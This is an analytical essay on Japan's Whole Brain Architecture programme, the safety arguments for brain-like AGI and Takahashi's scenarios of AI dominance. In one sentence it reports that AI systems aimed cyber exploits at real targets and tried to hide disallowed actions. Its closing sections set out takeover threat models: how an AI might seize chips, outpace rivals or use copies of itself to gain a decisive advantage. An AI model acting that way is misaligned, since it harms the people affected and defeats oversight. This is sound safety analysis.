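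Other recent datasets also provide descriptions but no running program. *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of TM25CILsSpiralingHypothesis* (Miyamoto, Tawatsuji and Yamakawa, 2025) encodes an existing theory of how habits form, in which control moves from a part of the striatum that supports goal-directed behaviour to a neighbouring part that supports habits, through dopamine-releasing cells. Yamauchi, Tawatsuji and colleagues, including Doya, described the layers of the cortex in the same format and made experimentally testable predictions about the layers' activity.

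WBAI has also used hackathons to get outsiders to build things. Entrants to the fifth could submit code and a trained agent from February 2020 until November 2021. The competition page, CodaLab's *The 5th Whole Brain Architecture Hackathon*, gives these dates but no scores or ranking, so it doesn't show how well the entries performed.

### Language models as readers of neuroscience

The programme's bottleneck is extracting brain anatomy from thousands of papers, and its researchers now use large language models for this. KAKEN, the public database of government research grants, lists a project led by Yamakawa, *Analysis of Behavior Change Using Brain Reference Architecture*, with a budget of 74.36 million yen (roughly $450,000) from June 2022 to March 2027. By the time of the project's KAKEN report for the 2023 fiscal year, his team had put data from about 250 papers into a database called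 BDBRA, relying heavily on language models.

The 250 papers are a start, but Fukawa's team had reviewed 77 just to locate path integration in and around the entorhinal cortex. At that rate, 250 papers would cover about three such questions. *A Roadmap for the Datafication of Comprehensive Anatomical Knowledge of the Brain* (Ashihara, Horiguchi and Yamakawa, 2024) concludes that covering the entire brain requires automatic extraction, and proposes a plan for developing it.

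The remaining difficulty is that a language model can produce a plausible connection that the paper never reported, and an error in the anatomy carries over into every design based on it. Ashihara (2025) wrote in *脳型 AI の基盤となる神経科学文献からの解剖学的知識の自動抽出*, a report on his 2024 grant, that people still did most of the recording by hand. He aimed to automate the checking as well as the extraction. The two accounts are compatible if language models collect candidate facts and people still decide which ones enter the specification.

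Yamakawa's team also wants language models to help design the functional diagrams. The models could help a lot with the step of the SCID method that calls for as many candidate designs as possible. They would help less with rejecting the wrong designs, because that depends on experimental evidence, which is thin for many brain regions. Reviewers could therefore end up with a longer list of candidates to check.

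### The 2025 conference session

On 30 May 2025 the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's annual conference held a session on the integration and emergence of intelligence, with Yamakawa and Taniguchi among the organisers. Yamakawa's talk was unusually frank about the state of the programme. More than eleven years after the first seminar, Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2025) wrote in the abstract of *A Study on the Brain-Morphic Software Implementation and Testing System (BITS)* that the WBA approach "struggles with building large-scale brain-inspired systems".

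They propose BITS as a remedy. For each component of a design, a developer chooses between simulated neurons that fire in spikes, which are closer to biology, and an ordinary, more abstract neural network, which needs less computing power. BITS then scores the program with largely the same fidelity tests that Yamakawa proposed in 2021, now organised into a development process.

In another talk, *定性神経ダイナミクスに基づいた Motif-wiring 設計手法の提案*, Tawatsuji, Maruyama and Yamakawa (2025) addressed gaps in neuroscience. They proposed simulating a circuit before building it, even if some of its mechanisms are unknown. Their method treats small recurring circuits as building blocks and uses qualitative reasoning, which predicts the general course of a system's behaviour without exact numbers. A designer could use it to discard an unworkable circuit early.

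Ichisugi's group at AIST presented its own brain-like design, which does not follow the BRA. *Designing a brain-like AGI architecture*, by Ichisugi, Naoto Takahashi and colleagues, describes a system with a small working memory, a current subgoal and a large set of learned rules. About five times a second, the system picks one rule, which either acts on the world or changes the contents of the memory. A chain of these internal changes amounts to reasoning. The system learns the value of each rule from reward and can reuse a learned routine in a new task.

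The group had tested the individual techniques and believed it could integrate them, but had not yet done so. It had paused work on its large-scale model of the cortex and was using ordinary symbol processing for some of the cortex's functions. Its medium-term goal, not yet met, was a demonstration, even a small one, that would convince people at a glance that brain-like AGI is possible.

### What happened to the 2021 expectation

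In 2021 the WBA researchers expected brain anatomy to speed up the development of AGI by ruling out most designs. As of late 2026, the most capable AI systems are large neural networks not designed from brain anatomy. They pass professional examinations, write and debug software, and handle many problems their developers never planned for, an ability Yamakawa defined as general intelligence. No whole-brain system of comparable ability is known. WBAI's target date of 2030 has not arrived, but language models have clearly been the faster route towards AGI so far.

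Language model developers avoided the search problem that motivated the approach, because they never had to work out which module should do what. They mostly stacked one kind of layer many times, and training on enormous amounts of data produced the range of abilities.

Tadahiro Taniguchi, Yamakawa and colleagues had also contrasted their design with single-purpose AI, which often only sorts inputs into categories and depends on labels written by people. This was a fair criticism of many systems in 2021. But a language model first learns by predicting unlabelled text, so it is a generative model too, and much of the criticism doesn't apply to it even though it doesn't copy the brain. They also called for a system that keeps learning throughout its life from its own body and senses, which is harder to achieve by training on a fixed collection of text.

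The comparison is unequal because Yamakawa's grant comes to about $90,000 a year, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. Even if the programme's other funding were ten times as large, the gap would be enormous, and nobody knows what a brain-based design would do with the same resources. Still, narrowing the search was meant to reduce the effort needed. If anatomy were a powerful shortcut, one might expect the programme to have produced a small system with a surprising range of abilities by now, and it hasn't. Its defenders can reply that generality should appear only once most of the brain is in place, but this is untested because the specification is unfinished.

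### What is still open

The approach has the best chance of being useful in robotics. Taniguchi pointed out that large robot models need a lot of data and computing power, and that a single model still cannot do everything. A household robot has to learn where things are in one particular home, and the SERKET robots were built for this kind of learning. His group already combines this approach with language models. In one system, a language model plans how to bring a cup to the kitchen, using what the robot has learned about the places and objects around it, and receives feedback on whether each step succeeded.

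The brain also needs far less data and energy than a large language model. A Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (JSPS) report on the International Research Center for Neurointelligence puts the brain's power use at about 20 watts. At that rate, a brain uses roughly 3.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years, much less than training such a model takes, although a trained model can serve millions of people. The centre, which is separate from the WBA programme, attributes the brain's efficiency to the balance of excitation and inhibition, new kinds of synaptic learning, sparse spikes and recurrent networks. The BRA records which cells excite or inhibit others and where the loops are, but it leaves out spikes and synaptic learning. Engineers could therefore copy the wiring correctly and still miss much of the efficiency. The spiking components in BITS might recover some of it.

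The value for neuroscience is also uncertain. In 2021 the University of Tokyo expected shared BRA data to improve the computational understanding of the brain and to help psychiatry. Japan's national digital-brain programme, which is also separate from WBA, has since moved away from relying on anatomy. It originally defined a digital brain as a mathematical model built from anatomical and physiological data. Its project leader, Shigeo Okabe, reported in slides for a government committee (*中核拠点におけるデジタル脳研究の今後の在り方について*, 2026) that this definition had proved too rigid, because researchers can design models that help predict brain function without such data. He also reported that the inner workings of many predictive models are becoming hard to access. The BRA still has a role here, because its diagrams at least assign each part a function that an experiment could refute.

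Brain organisation might also improve language models directly. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) adds a detachable module to existing models that handle several kinds of input, and trains the module's parts to correspond to seven large functional networks of the human brain. The benefits were largest where the original model had the most room to improve. The tests covered only three base models and parts of five benchmarks, mostly with one training run for each combination, so the effect may not hold up more widely. The module also follows the brain in much less detail than a BRA, and it adds to a finished language model instead of replacing it.

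### How the WBA researchers have responded

Taniguchi proposed updating the architecture's modules with transformers, the type of network behind language models, and his slides list ways of connecting SERKET to neural networks, image-and-language models and others. He also asked how a language model might map onto the BRA, and whether it corresponds only to the brain's language areas. One complication is that a language model learns from the writing of many people, whereas the BRA describes a typical individual brain. Taniguchi raised the possibility of making language models more like the human brain, but left open how to do it.

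Yamakawa's team has proposed a roadmap for a "brain-type" language model capable of emotionally rich interaction, starting with the amygdala's role in fear and motivation. In the BITS abstract, Yamakawa and colleagues acknowledged the remarkable performance of recent AI but said that modelling the human brain remained a crucial challenge. They still hoped to contribute to AGI, but their case for the work had changed since 2021, when it rested on reaching AGI faster. Yamakawa and Koichi Takahashi have meanwhile turned much of their attention to how societies of AIs might behave.

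Ichisugi has conceded the least to large language models. He and his co-authors wrote that if more researchers joined this line of work, it could produce a human-like intelligence that extensions of today's language models cannot reach. They have not yet shown a complete working system that would support this claim. Ichisugi wrote in the slides for the talk *強化学習で行動・推論・対話の制御プログラムを獲得する脳型AGIアーキテクチャの設計* (2025) that he planned to retire at the end of the 2025 fiscal year.

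## Why its researchers expect a brain-like AGI to be safer

The case for the WBA approach as the fastest route to AGI has weakened, but its researchers always wanted to copy the brain partly because they expected the result to be safer. In a 2017 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Yamakawa named two merits before development speed: a brain-like AGI would have "an affinity for humans", and all of humanity could share it. Arakawa made a similar case in a 2019 conference talk, *Socially Beneficial Agents with Biologically Inspired Artificial Intelligence*. Neither had a whole-brain system to test, so their arguments depend entirely on their premises.

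### A mind built like ours

Yamakawa thought that developers who copied the brain would have less trouble giving an AI "the same behavior and sense of values as humans". Spelled out, his argument goes like this:

1. The way people behave, and what they care about, comes largely from how the brain is organised.
2. An AGI with the same organisation will therefore tend to behave as people do and care about similar things.
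3. People find it easier to understand and predict a mind like their own than an unfamiliar one.
4. So people will find a brain-like AGI comparatively easy to communicate with, even once it is more intelligent than they are.

His example was a childcare AI, which has to understand how a child feels. He thought this was the same problem as value alignment, which Western safety groups were discussing.

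Arakawa was less sure. He reasoned that humans and a brain-like AI would have a similar "constitution" and therefore a common background, but he put question marks after both "easier to understand each other" and "easier to communicate".

The third step is reasonable, but the first two are weaker because anatomy is only part of what makes a person. The Dwango laboratory was studying how children develop a naive understanding of the physical world, and Yamakawa explained that an AI that doesn't acquire such knowledge the way a child does "will not grow in the same way as a human". On that view, a human-like AGI needs something like a childhood as well as a brain-like architecture. Even both may not be enough. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap by mostly American neuroscientists and AI researchers, point out that even identical twins can have very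 different lives.

The conclusion also has to hold once superintelligence arrives, which Yamakawa expected within months of human-level AGI. The AGIs could redesign themselves in that time, and if the better designs are less like a brain, the resemblance will fade just when people need it most. A brain-like AGI might choose to keep its human-like qualities, but people would then be relying on its motives rather than its brain-like structure.

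Language models have since shown that an AI can learn to communicate easily with people from human writing, without a brain-like design. But this hasn't made them predictable. Lindsey (2026), writing for an Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Yamakawa could reply that language models only imitate how people talk, whereas a brain-like AGI would share the mechanisms that produce the talk. The distinction is fair, but nobody can yet test whether it matters.

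### Copying human faults

Arakawa acknowledged that the more an AI resembles people, the more of their faults it may have. Some humans, he said, are "bad, really bad", and humans can also become mentally ill. But he said simulation would help with both problems. Researchers could use a simulated mind to find out where human badness comes from and then control it in AI. They could also simulate mental disorders, which might help to cure them.

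A researcher can switch off one module of a program, watch what changes and then restore it, which nobody could do to a person. But the approach in Arakawa's reply is dangerous, because researchers would have to build a mind capable of serious wrongdoing before they knew how to control it. This might be fine for a weak simulation on an isolated computer, but it is a much worse idea for a system near human level if Yamakawa was right about how quickly such a system could improve. The brain reference architecture also leaves out most of the chemistry inside neurons, so a program that follows it may not reproduce the disorders that Arakawa hoped to study.

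Mineault and colleagues agree that a naive copy of the brain would reproduce human weaknesses as well as strengths. Even copying an exemplary person, such as Gandhi, would raise hard questions about identity and values. They recommend copying selectively, keeping robust perception, cooperation and the ability to work out what others are thinking, while avoiding the known pitfalls.

Engineers following the WBA approach would find it harder to leave out parts of the brain they dislike, because Yamakawa and colleagues expect general intelligence to come from the whole architecture. The circuits behind aggression or favouritism, for example, may also serve an essential function.

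### Wiring without motives

An AI that copies only part of the brain could be less safe than one that copies all of it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that a partly brain-like AI might have the brain's capability without human motives. A complete emulation of one person would at least start out with that person's motives, but an AI that borrows only the brain's methods of learning could have almost any goal. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares the safety of three routes to AGI: building it from scratch, basing it loosely on the brain, and emulating a whole brain. The WBA approach falls in the second group, the one Bostrom was worried about.

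Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has developed this concern in much more detail. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises his theory, which divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It learns during the animal's life, much like a neural network that starts with random weights. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and rewards that shape what the rest of the brain learns.

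In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes argues that the aspects of brain-like AGI that matter for safety would have much in common with actor-critic reinforcement learning. Yamakawa's basal ganglia example uses the same method, though Byrnes adds a learned model of the world and a critic that tracks several kinds of value. The critic in Yamakawa's example learns its value estimates from experience, but the reward, r, has to come from somewhere else, because the error formula doesn't determine what it should be.

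Suppose a childcare robot's only reward is 1 point when a crying child stops crying. Giving the child sweets works within the first minute, while comforting the child takes ten. If the discount γ is 0.9 per minute, sweets have a value of 1 and comforting has a value of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. A robot with a perfect copy of the human basal ganglia would learn to give sweets whenever the child cries. A good parent wouldn't, because a parent also cares about the child's health, which the robot's designer forgot to include in the reward.

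Byrnes thinks the hard part is the reward function. In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!*, he still calls using a brain-like AGI safely "an open technical problem". Recent progress in AI doesn't resolve it, according to the summary in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. The Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous* covers his distinction between two kinds of solution. A "controlled AGI" would have a reward function that makes it want what its designers want. A "social-instinct AGI" would have something like the innate drives behind human compassion and friendship. Yamakawa's hopes are closest to the second kind, but researchers would first have to work out what those drives are and how to program them.

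If Byrnes is right, the WBA programme has mostly studied the parts of the brain that matter least for motives. Its main designs cover the hippocampus, cortex, amygdala and striatum, all of which he places in the learning subsystem. A finished brain reference architecture would also include the hypothalamus and brainstem, but WBAI's rules call for mainly rodent data for regions below the neocortex. Rats and people share basic drives such as hunger and fear, but the social instincts that make people considerate, which a safe AGI would need most, may be rather different. Anatomy is also a poor guide to what a reward circuit responds to, because it can show that a group of cells influences dopamine but not whether those cells react to sugar or to a friend's approval.

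Byrnes's division is a theory and could be wrong in places, but the objection doesn't depend on exactly where the boundary lies. Any brain-like learner needs a source of reward, and its designers have to get that source right.

### What the NeuroAI roadmap would do differently

Mineault and colleagues also hope that neuroscience can make AI safer. They assess eight proposals, one of which directly addresses Byrnes's problem. Researchers would infer the brain's reward functions from behaviour, from neural networks trained on similar tasks and from comparisons between species. Others include training AI systems on recordings of brain activity and copying the way the senses cope with unfamiliar input. They describe many of the proposals as embryonic.

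They differ from the WBA researchers in two ways. They prefer work that improves safety without drastically increasing capability, which the WBA approach can't do because its purpose is to build AGI. They also doubt that any single level of description is enough. Simulating the brain's biophysics in detail is probably many years away, but a design that follows only the brain's overall tasks or algorithms may miss details that matter for safety. WBAI has committed to the mesoscopic level, mainly because programmers can work with it.

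*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is much more pessimistic about this kind of work. It argues that researchers can't reach full emulation without first gaining partial understandings of the brain, and that any powerful ones will end up with developers who only want more capable AI. By the same reasoning, WBAI's specification would be either too weak to matter or useful to those developers. This argument is too simple, because safety researchers could use the same knowledge, but WBAI does publish its data for anyone to download, including those developers.

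### Can people see inside it?

Yamakawa observed in 2017 that nobody can divide general intelligence into parts by hand, because it emerges from many connected, learned features. He thought a brain-based design would still be "a functional assembly of parts that can still be broken down and used". He presented this as a way to develop AGI faster, but it also suggests a safety argument. If each module corresponds to a brain region with a known function, engineers can inspect the module for fear or the one that predicts reward. Arakawa made the link to safety explicitly, noting that machine-learning systems are generally black boxes and that simulated humans might make them somewhat easier to understand.

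This argument is strongest when applied to the signals between modules. In the SERKET robots, for instance, one module sends another the probability that an object is a cup, and a person can read that probability. A functional diagram in the brain reference architecture also lists what each component is supposed to send.

The modules are harder to understand on the inside, because each is a machine-learning system. Byrnes argues that understanding the brain well enough to build a brain-like AGI is far easier than understanding the brain, and he loosely compares the first task to knowing how to train an image-recognition network. Engineers routinely train such networks without knowing what the networks have learned, and they could build a working artificial amygdala without knowing what it had learned either.

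A module's label can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recalls a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistics found "activity" related to the people's emotions. Several methods for interpreting AI have a similar flaw and can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The paper also mentions that a brain region rarely has just one cognitive function, a long-standing problem in neuroscience. Knowing that a module stands for the amygdala therefore doesn't establish that it computes fear.

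Ordinary networks have turned out to be less opaque than Arakawa assumed. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence that networks are hopelessly tangled, including evidence he had helped to collect. The usual theory, superposition, is that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones, so researchers had been training second networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to untangle the first. In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. He now estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, taken separately) have one main job, and only 2–4% remain mysterious. He calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the numbers depend on what counts as one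 job.

Other researchers have found supporting evidence:

- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features from sparse autoencoders, and used them to trace how a model produces its output.
- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a follow-up that Cammarata co-wrote, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model's expert modules. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The team's written descriptions of neurons also let another model predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text.
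- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, working at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron adds "John" when the subject is John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also when it is the writer of the fourth Gospel. These subjects are unrelated but the output is the same. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

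Researchers disagree about how much this means. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports harsher reactions from Chris Potts of Stanford, who considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimated that less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings are understood. Size is also a problem, because even if each neuron might be readable, there could still be far too many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token (a word or piece of one), but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed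 about twenty times as many as the smallest.

Understanding what the parts do is also not enough to predict what the whole system will do. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in a model, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully understanding how networks work to present-day safety problems, partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

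These results have weakened the WBA argument without refuting it. "Black box" is now too strong a term for ordinary networks, at least at the level of single neurons. The brain reference architecture assumes that each group of same-type neurons carries one meaning, but the evidence for this comes from only a few well-studied brain regions. Interpretability researchers can test a comparable claim about artificial networks more easily, since they can record and switch off any neuron in a working model. A brain-like AGI might still have clearer signals between its modules if training didn't change what those signals meant.

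### A go-between for stranger minds

Yamakawa also expected some AIs to monitor others, and he thought people could communicate easily with a human-like AGI. Together, these views suggest that such an AGI could mediate between people and superintelligences that other developers may build and that people can't understand. The human-like AGI would be intelligent enough to follow the superintelligences and similar enough to people to explain what it found.

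The weak point is the mediator's ability to understand an alien mind. Resembling a human helps it talk to humans, but does not help with this and might even give it human blind spots. It would have to rely on intelligence alone, which any other AGI could also have. People would also struggle to check its work, just as a negotiator struggles to check the only available interpreter. Several mediators could check one another, but mediators built from the same brain specification might well make the same mistakes. A language model that explains another system's behaviour would face much the same difficulties, so it is unclear what the brain-like design adds.

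### A public good that anyone could misuse

Finally, Yamakawa argues that if many people build AGI together as a public good, it will be hard for a private owner to monopolize, which is why WBAI develops openly. The brain gives these developers a common plan. Openness might also reduce racing between developers, since nobody gains much by being less careful in order to finish first if everyone gets the result.

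Developing AGI openly doesn't guarantee that control of it will be shared, though. A company with far more computing power could download the public specification, add its own improvements and keep the finished AGI to itself. Openness could also help developers who are behind catch up, which would give the leader more reason to hurry.

Yamakawa's own remarks in the same interview support a more serious objection. He compared the progress of technology to moving from a large field, where everyone has a bamboo spear, to a small room full of bombs. He said ten people in that room could watch and trust one another, but ten billion could not. He considered the growing number of decision-makers able to destroy humanity the biggest problem of all, and suggested estimating humanity's "half-life" from how many there are and how many would choose to do it.

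He gave no result, but a simple version is easy to work out. If N people each have a small, independent probability p of causing extinction in a given year, the half-life is about

ln 2 / (N × p)

Suppose each person has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of pressing the button. With ten people, the half-life is about 69 million years. With 10 million people, the number Yamakawa mentioned, it drops to about 69 years. He pointed out that a real calculation would also have to include everyone trying to stop the button from being pressed. But if anyone can download and run a dangerous AGI, more people can press the button, and defenders would need to improve enormously to compensate.

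The two positions are compatible if "public good" means public ownership rather than unrestricted access. Yamakawa seems to have wanted something like this. He said the benefits depended on developing the architecture under control, proposed a network kill switch for AI that runs in the cloud, and expected international bodies, governments and companies to control AI together. But a network kill switch can't stop a copy running on someone's own computer, so WBAI would have to start withholding some of its work before the AGI worked. Its commitment to open development leaves unclear when that would happen and who would decide.

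## Takahashi's four futures and the case for an ecosystem of AIs

Hopes for a friendly brain-like AGI mostly concern the character of a single system. Takahashi's *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2018) instead considers how many powerful AIs there will be and whether one could dominate the others. It sorts the possible outcomes into four scenarios and looks for the limits that separate them, without trying to predict which will happen. Takahashi first presented the paper in Japanese, and an English version that Arakawa helped translate followed in 2023.

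| Scenario | Can AIs act without human instructions? | Could one AI come to dominate? |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-bound | No, their abilities stay below the human level | No |
| Ecosystem | Yes | No, technical limits stop every AI too early |
| Multipolar | Yes | Yes, but treaties or the AIs' own interactions have prevented it |
| Singleton | Yes | Yes, and one has |

The table follows the order in which Takahashi thinks the scenarios branch off. If AIs never become autonomous, the result is the upper-bound scenario. If they become autonomous but other limits hold, the result is the ecosystem scenario. If those limits also fail, the outcome depends on whether politics, or some built-in restraint on acquiring resources, can keep a multipolar world from turning into a singleton.

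To dominate, an AI needs what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take over the world completely. Takahashi defined it more specifically as a lead large enough for one agent to counter every move its opponents could make. An AI could overpower weaker opponents without meeting this definition. A chess grandmaster, for example, doesn't have a perfect answer to every line of play, but she still beats beginners because they don't find the lines that could trouble her.

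The AIs in an ecosystem may be less intelligent than people, about as intelligent, or far more so. Takahashi wrote that an ecosystem of superintelligences would differ from the multipolar scenario only in that no member could ever gain a decisive strategic advantage. People living in either world might be unable to tell which one they were in.

Takahashi assumed that people, given enough resources, will develop any technology that physics allows, and that someone will develop the profitable ones. He also assumed that inventions spread at a constant rate, so competitors eventually share them, and that temporary imbalances of power even out, although an accident can occasionally make one permanent. The last two assumptions already favour the ecosystem scenario, because if leads normally fade, a singleton can arise only if something exceptional happens.

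### Autonomy and self-improvement

The first of Takahashi's six constraints is on autonomy, which requires an AI to cope with unusual situations and a changing environment. He argued that physics doesn't rule this out, because a machine that computed exactly what a brain computes would have the same abilities. But the resources needed were unknown, and researchers still disagreed about how much of human versatility comes from having a body and learning from experience. Engineers who couldn't design a human-level AI directly might still design a simpler one that could improve itself to that level. By 2026, coding agents could carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, which makes the upper-bound scenario hard to defend.

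The second constraint is on self-improvement. Takahashi asked whether an AI with a fixed amount of computing power could design another that was faster or more capable than itself. He thought the answer depended largely on modularity. Suppose an AI has ten modules and there are ten possible designs for each. Testing every combination takes 10 billion trials, but if the modules barely affect one another, the AI can improve each one separately in 100 trials. Nobody had tested whether a human-level intelligence could be divided into such independent modules. Evolutionary search would also work in principle, but its speed would be limited by how fast the AI could simulate each candidate.

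This puts Takahashi's argument in some tension with the WBA approach, which he also helped to lead. A brain-like AGI made of separate modules might be easier for people to inspect, but by his reasoning it would also be easier for the AGI to redesign. If the approach succeeded, it would weaken one of the obstacles to a singleton. Language models have since improved greatly without a brain-like division into modules, so modularity may be less of a precondition than he thought.

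### Redoing the energy calculation

The third constraint is energy. Erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat, known as the Landauer limit:

E = k_B T ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this gives 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Takahashi estimated that a calculation with N bits of precision erases about N bits on ideal hardware and N log N bits on more realistic hardware. For N = 10, this is 10 to 33 bits, using base-2 logarithms. He compared the result with the brain, which he estimated performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second on 10 watts. Some of his figures are heavily rounded.

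| Quantity | Takahashi's figure | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit per bit at 300 K | 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ J | 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ J |
| One transistor switch (10⁻¹⁷ J) relative to the limit | about 10,000 times | about 3,500 times |
| Minimum energy for a 10-bit calculation | about 10⁻¹⁸ J | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ J |
| Brain's energy per calculation | 10⁻¹⁵ J (implied) | 10⁻¹⁵ J |
| Brain relative to the minimum | 1,000 times (implied) | about 10,000 to 35,000 times |

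His main conclusion was that physics does not prohibit an ordinary commercial device from computing as much as a brain. The corrected figures strengthen this conclusion, since the minimum energy is 10 to 35 times lower than he wrote. The conclusion would hold even if the brain did 100 times as many calculations as estimated on the same power, because each calculation would still use about 100 times the higher of the two minimum energies.

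Takahashi also concluded that an ordinary digital computer would need a large amount of energy to far surpass humans. This is true in a sense, but the physical limit leaves enormous room. A 100-megawatt data centre as efficient as the brain could do the calculations of 10 million brains, and the Landauer limit would allow thousands of times more. The efficiency of actual chips will matter long before thermodynamics does. Takahashi noted that the limit doesn't apply to computations that lose no information, which some quantum or DNA computers might perform. He accepted that energy might not be a fundamental barrier, and considered the speed of light a much stricter limit.

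### Waiting for experiments

The fourth constraint is on updating physical infrastructure. To become much more capable without using more resources, an AI will eventually need better hardware. New hardware may depend on physical effects that nobody has studied, and experiments on them take time, however intelligent the experimenter is. Simulation often won't help, because simulating unfamiliar physics means calculating at a finer level than the effect itself, which is usually slower than observing it.

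A recent report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT offers some support for this. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, the report found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps less in the laboratory.

However, Takahashi made an exception for AIs whose design is still poorly optimised. Such an AI can improve its software on the chips it already has, and it could also acquire more chips of the existing kind. He called this second route an outward intelligence explosion, in which an agent takes control of most of the world's computing resources. In an inward explosion, the agent keeps upgrading its own hardware. Slow physics experiments mainly hold back the inward kind.

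### Prediction and distance

The fifth constraint is on relative advantage, or how far one AI can get ahead of its rivals. Takahashi argued that if the AIs have roughly similar physical resources and incomplete information, the winner will be the one that predicts what the others will do. Its predictions have to reach further ahead than a rival's reaction time and the delay in communicating with it, or they will arrive too late to use. But the computation needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so he concluded that more computing power generally brings only a logarithmic benefit.

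For example, if each further step doubles the work, predicting n steps ahead costs

C = 2ⁿ, so n = log₂ C

Under this assumption, an AI with 1,000 times as much computing power as its rival can look only about ten steps further ahead, so a small lead in computing power gives very little advantage.

The sixth constraint, locality, is that an agent can't respond as a whole faster than signals travel between its parts. Takahashi compared this to the human brain, whose response time of about 100 milliseconds reflects its size and the speed of its nerve signals. He also drew on integrated information theory, which holds that a unified conscious experience requires the parts of a system to share information, but the delay would exist even if that theory were wrong.

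Even for an AI spread over the whole planet, the delay would be shorter than a person's reaction time. Two computers on opposite sides of the Earth are about 20,000 kilometres apart along the surface, and light covers that distance in 67 milliseconds. Locality would matter in a cyberattack that lasts milliseconds, but hardly at all in a struggle over factories or governments that lasts months.

### What CAP and FLP rule out

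An AI could try to avoid these delays by placing copies of itself around the world in advance and letting each one handle local events. The copies would then need to agree on what they were doing. Takahashi used two theorems about distributed computer systems to argue that this approach has limits.

According to Brewer's CAP theorem, a system of computers that hold copies of the same information cannot guarantee three desirable properties at once: consistency (every copy gives the same up-to-date answer), availability (every request gets an answer) and partition tolerance (the system keeps working when the network splits). For example, an AI might have copies in Tokyo and London that share a plan. If the connection between them fails and something urgent happens in Tokyo, the copy there can either change the plan alone, leaving London to follow an old version, or wait for the connection to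 come back.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson published the FLP theorem in 1985. They proved that if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one computer may fail, no fixed procedure can guarantee that a group of computers will reach agreement in finite time. The difficulty is that the other computers can't tell whether a silent one has failed or is just slow.

Takahashi acknowledged that engineers can usually get around both problems if they have time to wait for repairs. He concluded from the theorems only that there is a limit to the response speed a distributed system can guarantee. This is a fair and rather modest reading. Neither theorem gives a limit in seconds or caps how much the copies can compute together. CAP forces a choice only while the network is split. FLP rules out a guarantee of agreement, but real systems routinely reach agreement by setting deadlines or making random choices.

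The theorems on the limits of distributed systems also apply to the AI's opponents, so they could help a would-be singleton. Ten AIs that want to stop an eleventh have to agree on a response, perhaps over a network that the eleventh is attacking. If the eleventh runs in a single building, it has less need to coordinate.

### Do small leads stay small?

Takahashi's case against a singleton depends mostly on the fifth constraint, and there are several problems with it. First, he wrote that many problems need polynomial or exponential amounts of computation, but the logarithmic benefit follows only in the exponential case. If the work grows with the cube of the number of variables, 1,000 times the computing power lets an AI handle ten times as many variables, which could be a large advantage. Better algorithms or good approximations could also greatly reduce the computation that a hard prediction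 problem needs in practice.

A small advantage in foresight can produce a large advantage in results. In chess, the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with the number of moves ahead, but a program that searches a few moves deeper than a similar program will usually beat it.

His argument also starts by assuming that agents have similar amounts of matter and energy, which would not be true of an AI that controlled most of the world's chips. Takahashi thought an AI would have to overcome the constraints on both relative advantage and locality to gain that control, which he considered very demanding. But it might not have to predict better than everyone else, because a company or government could buy or seize the chips and hand the AI control of them. Once the AI had a majority, it could try to stop rivals from getting more.

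An AI could also get ahead by copying itself. A thousand copies testing a thousand chip designs don't need to stay in agreement while they work. They can compare results after a week, so the limits on distributed systems barely affect them. If they discover something that improves all the copies, they could turn a lead in computing power into a lead in technology without reacting faster than a rival.

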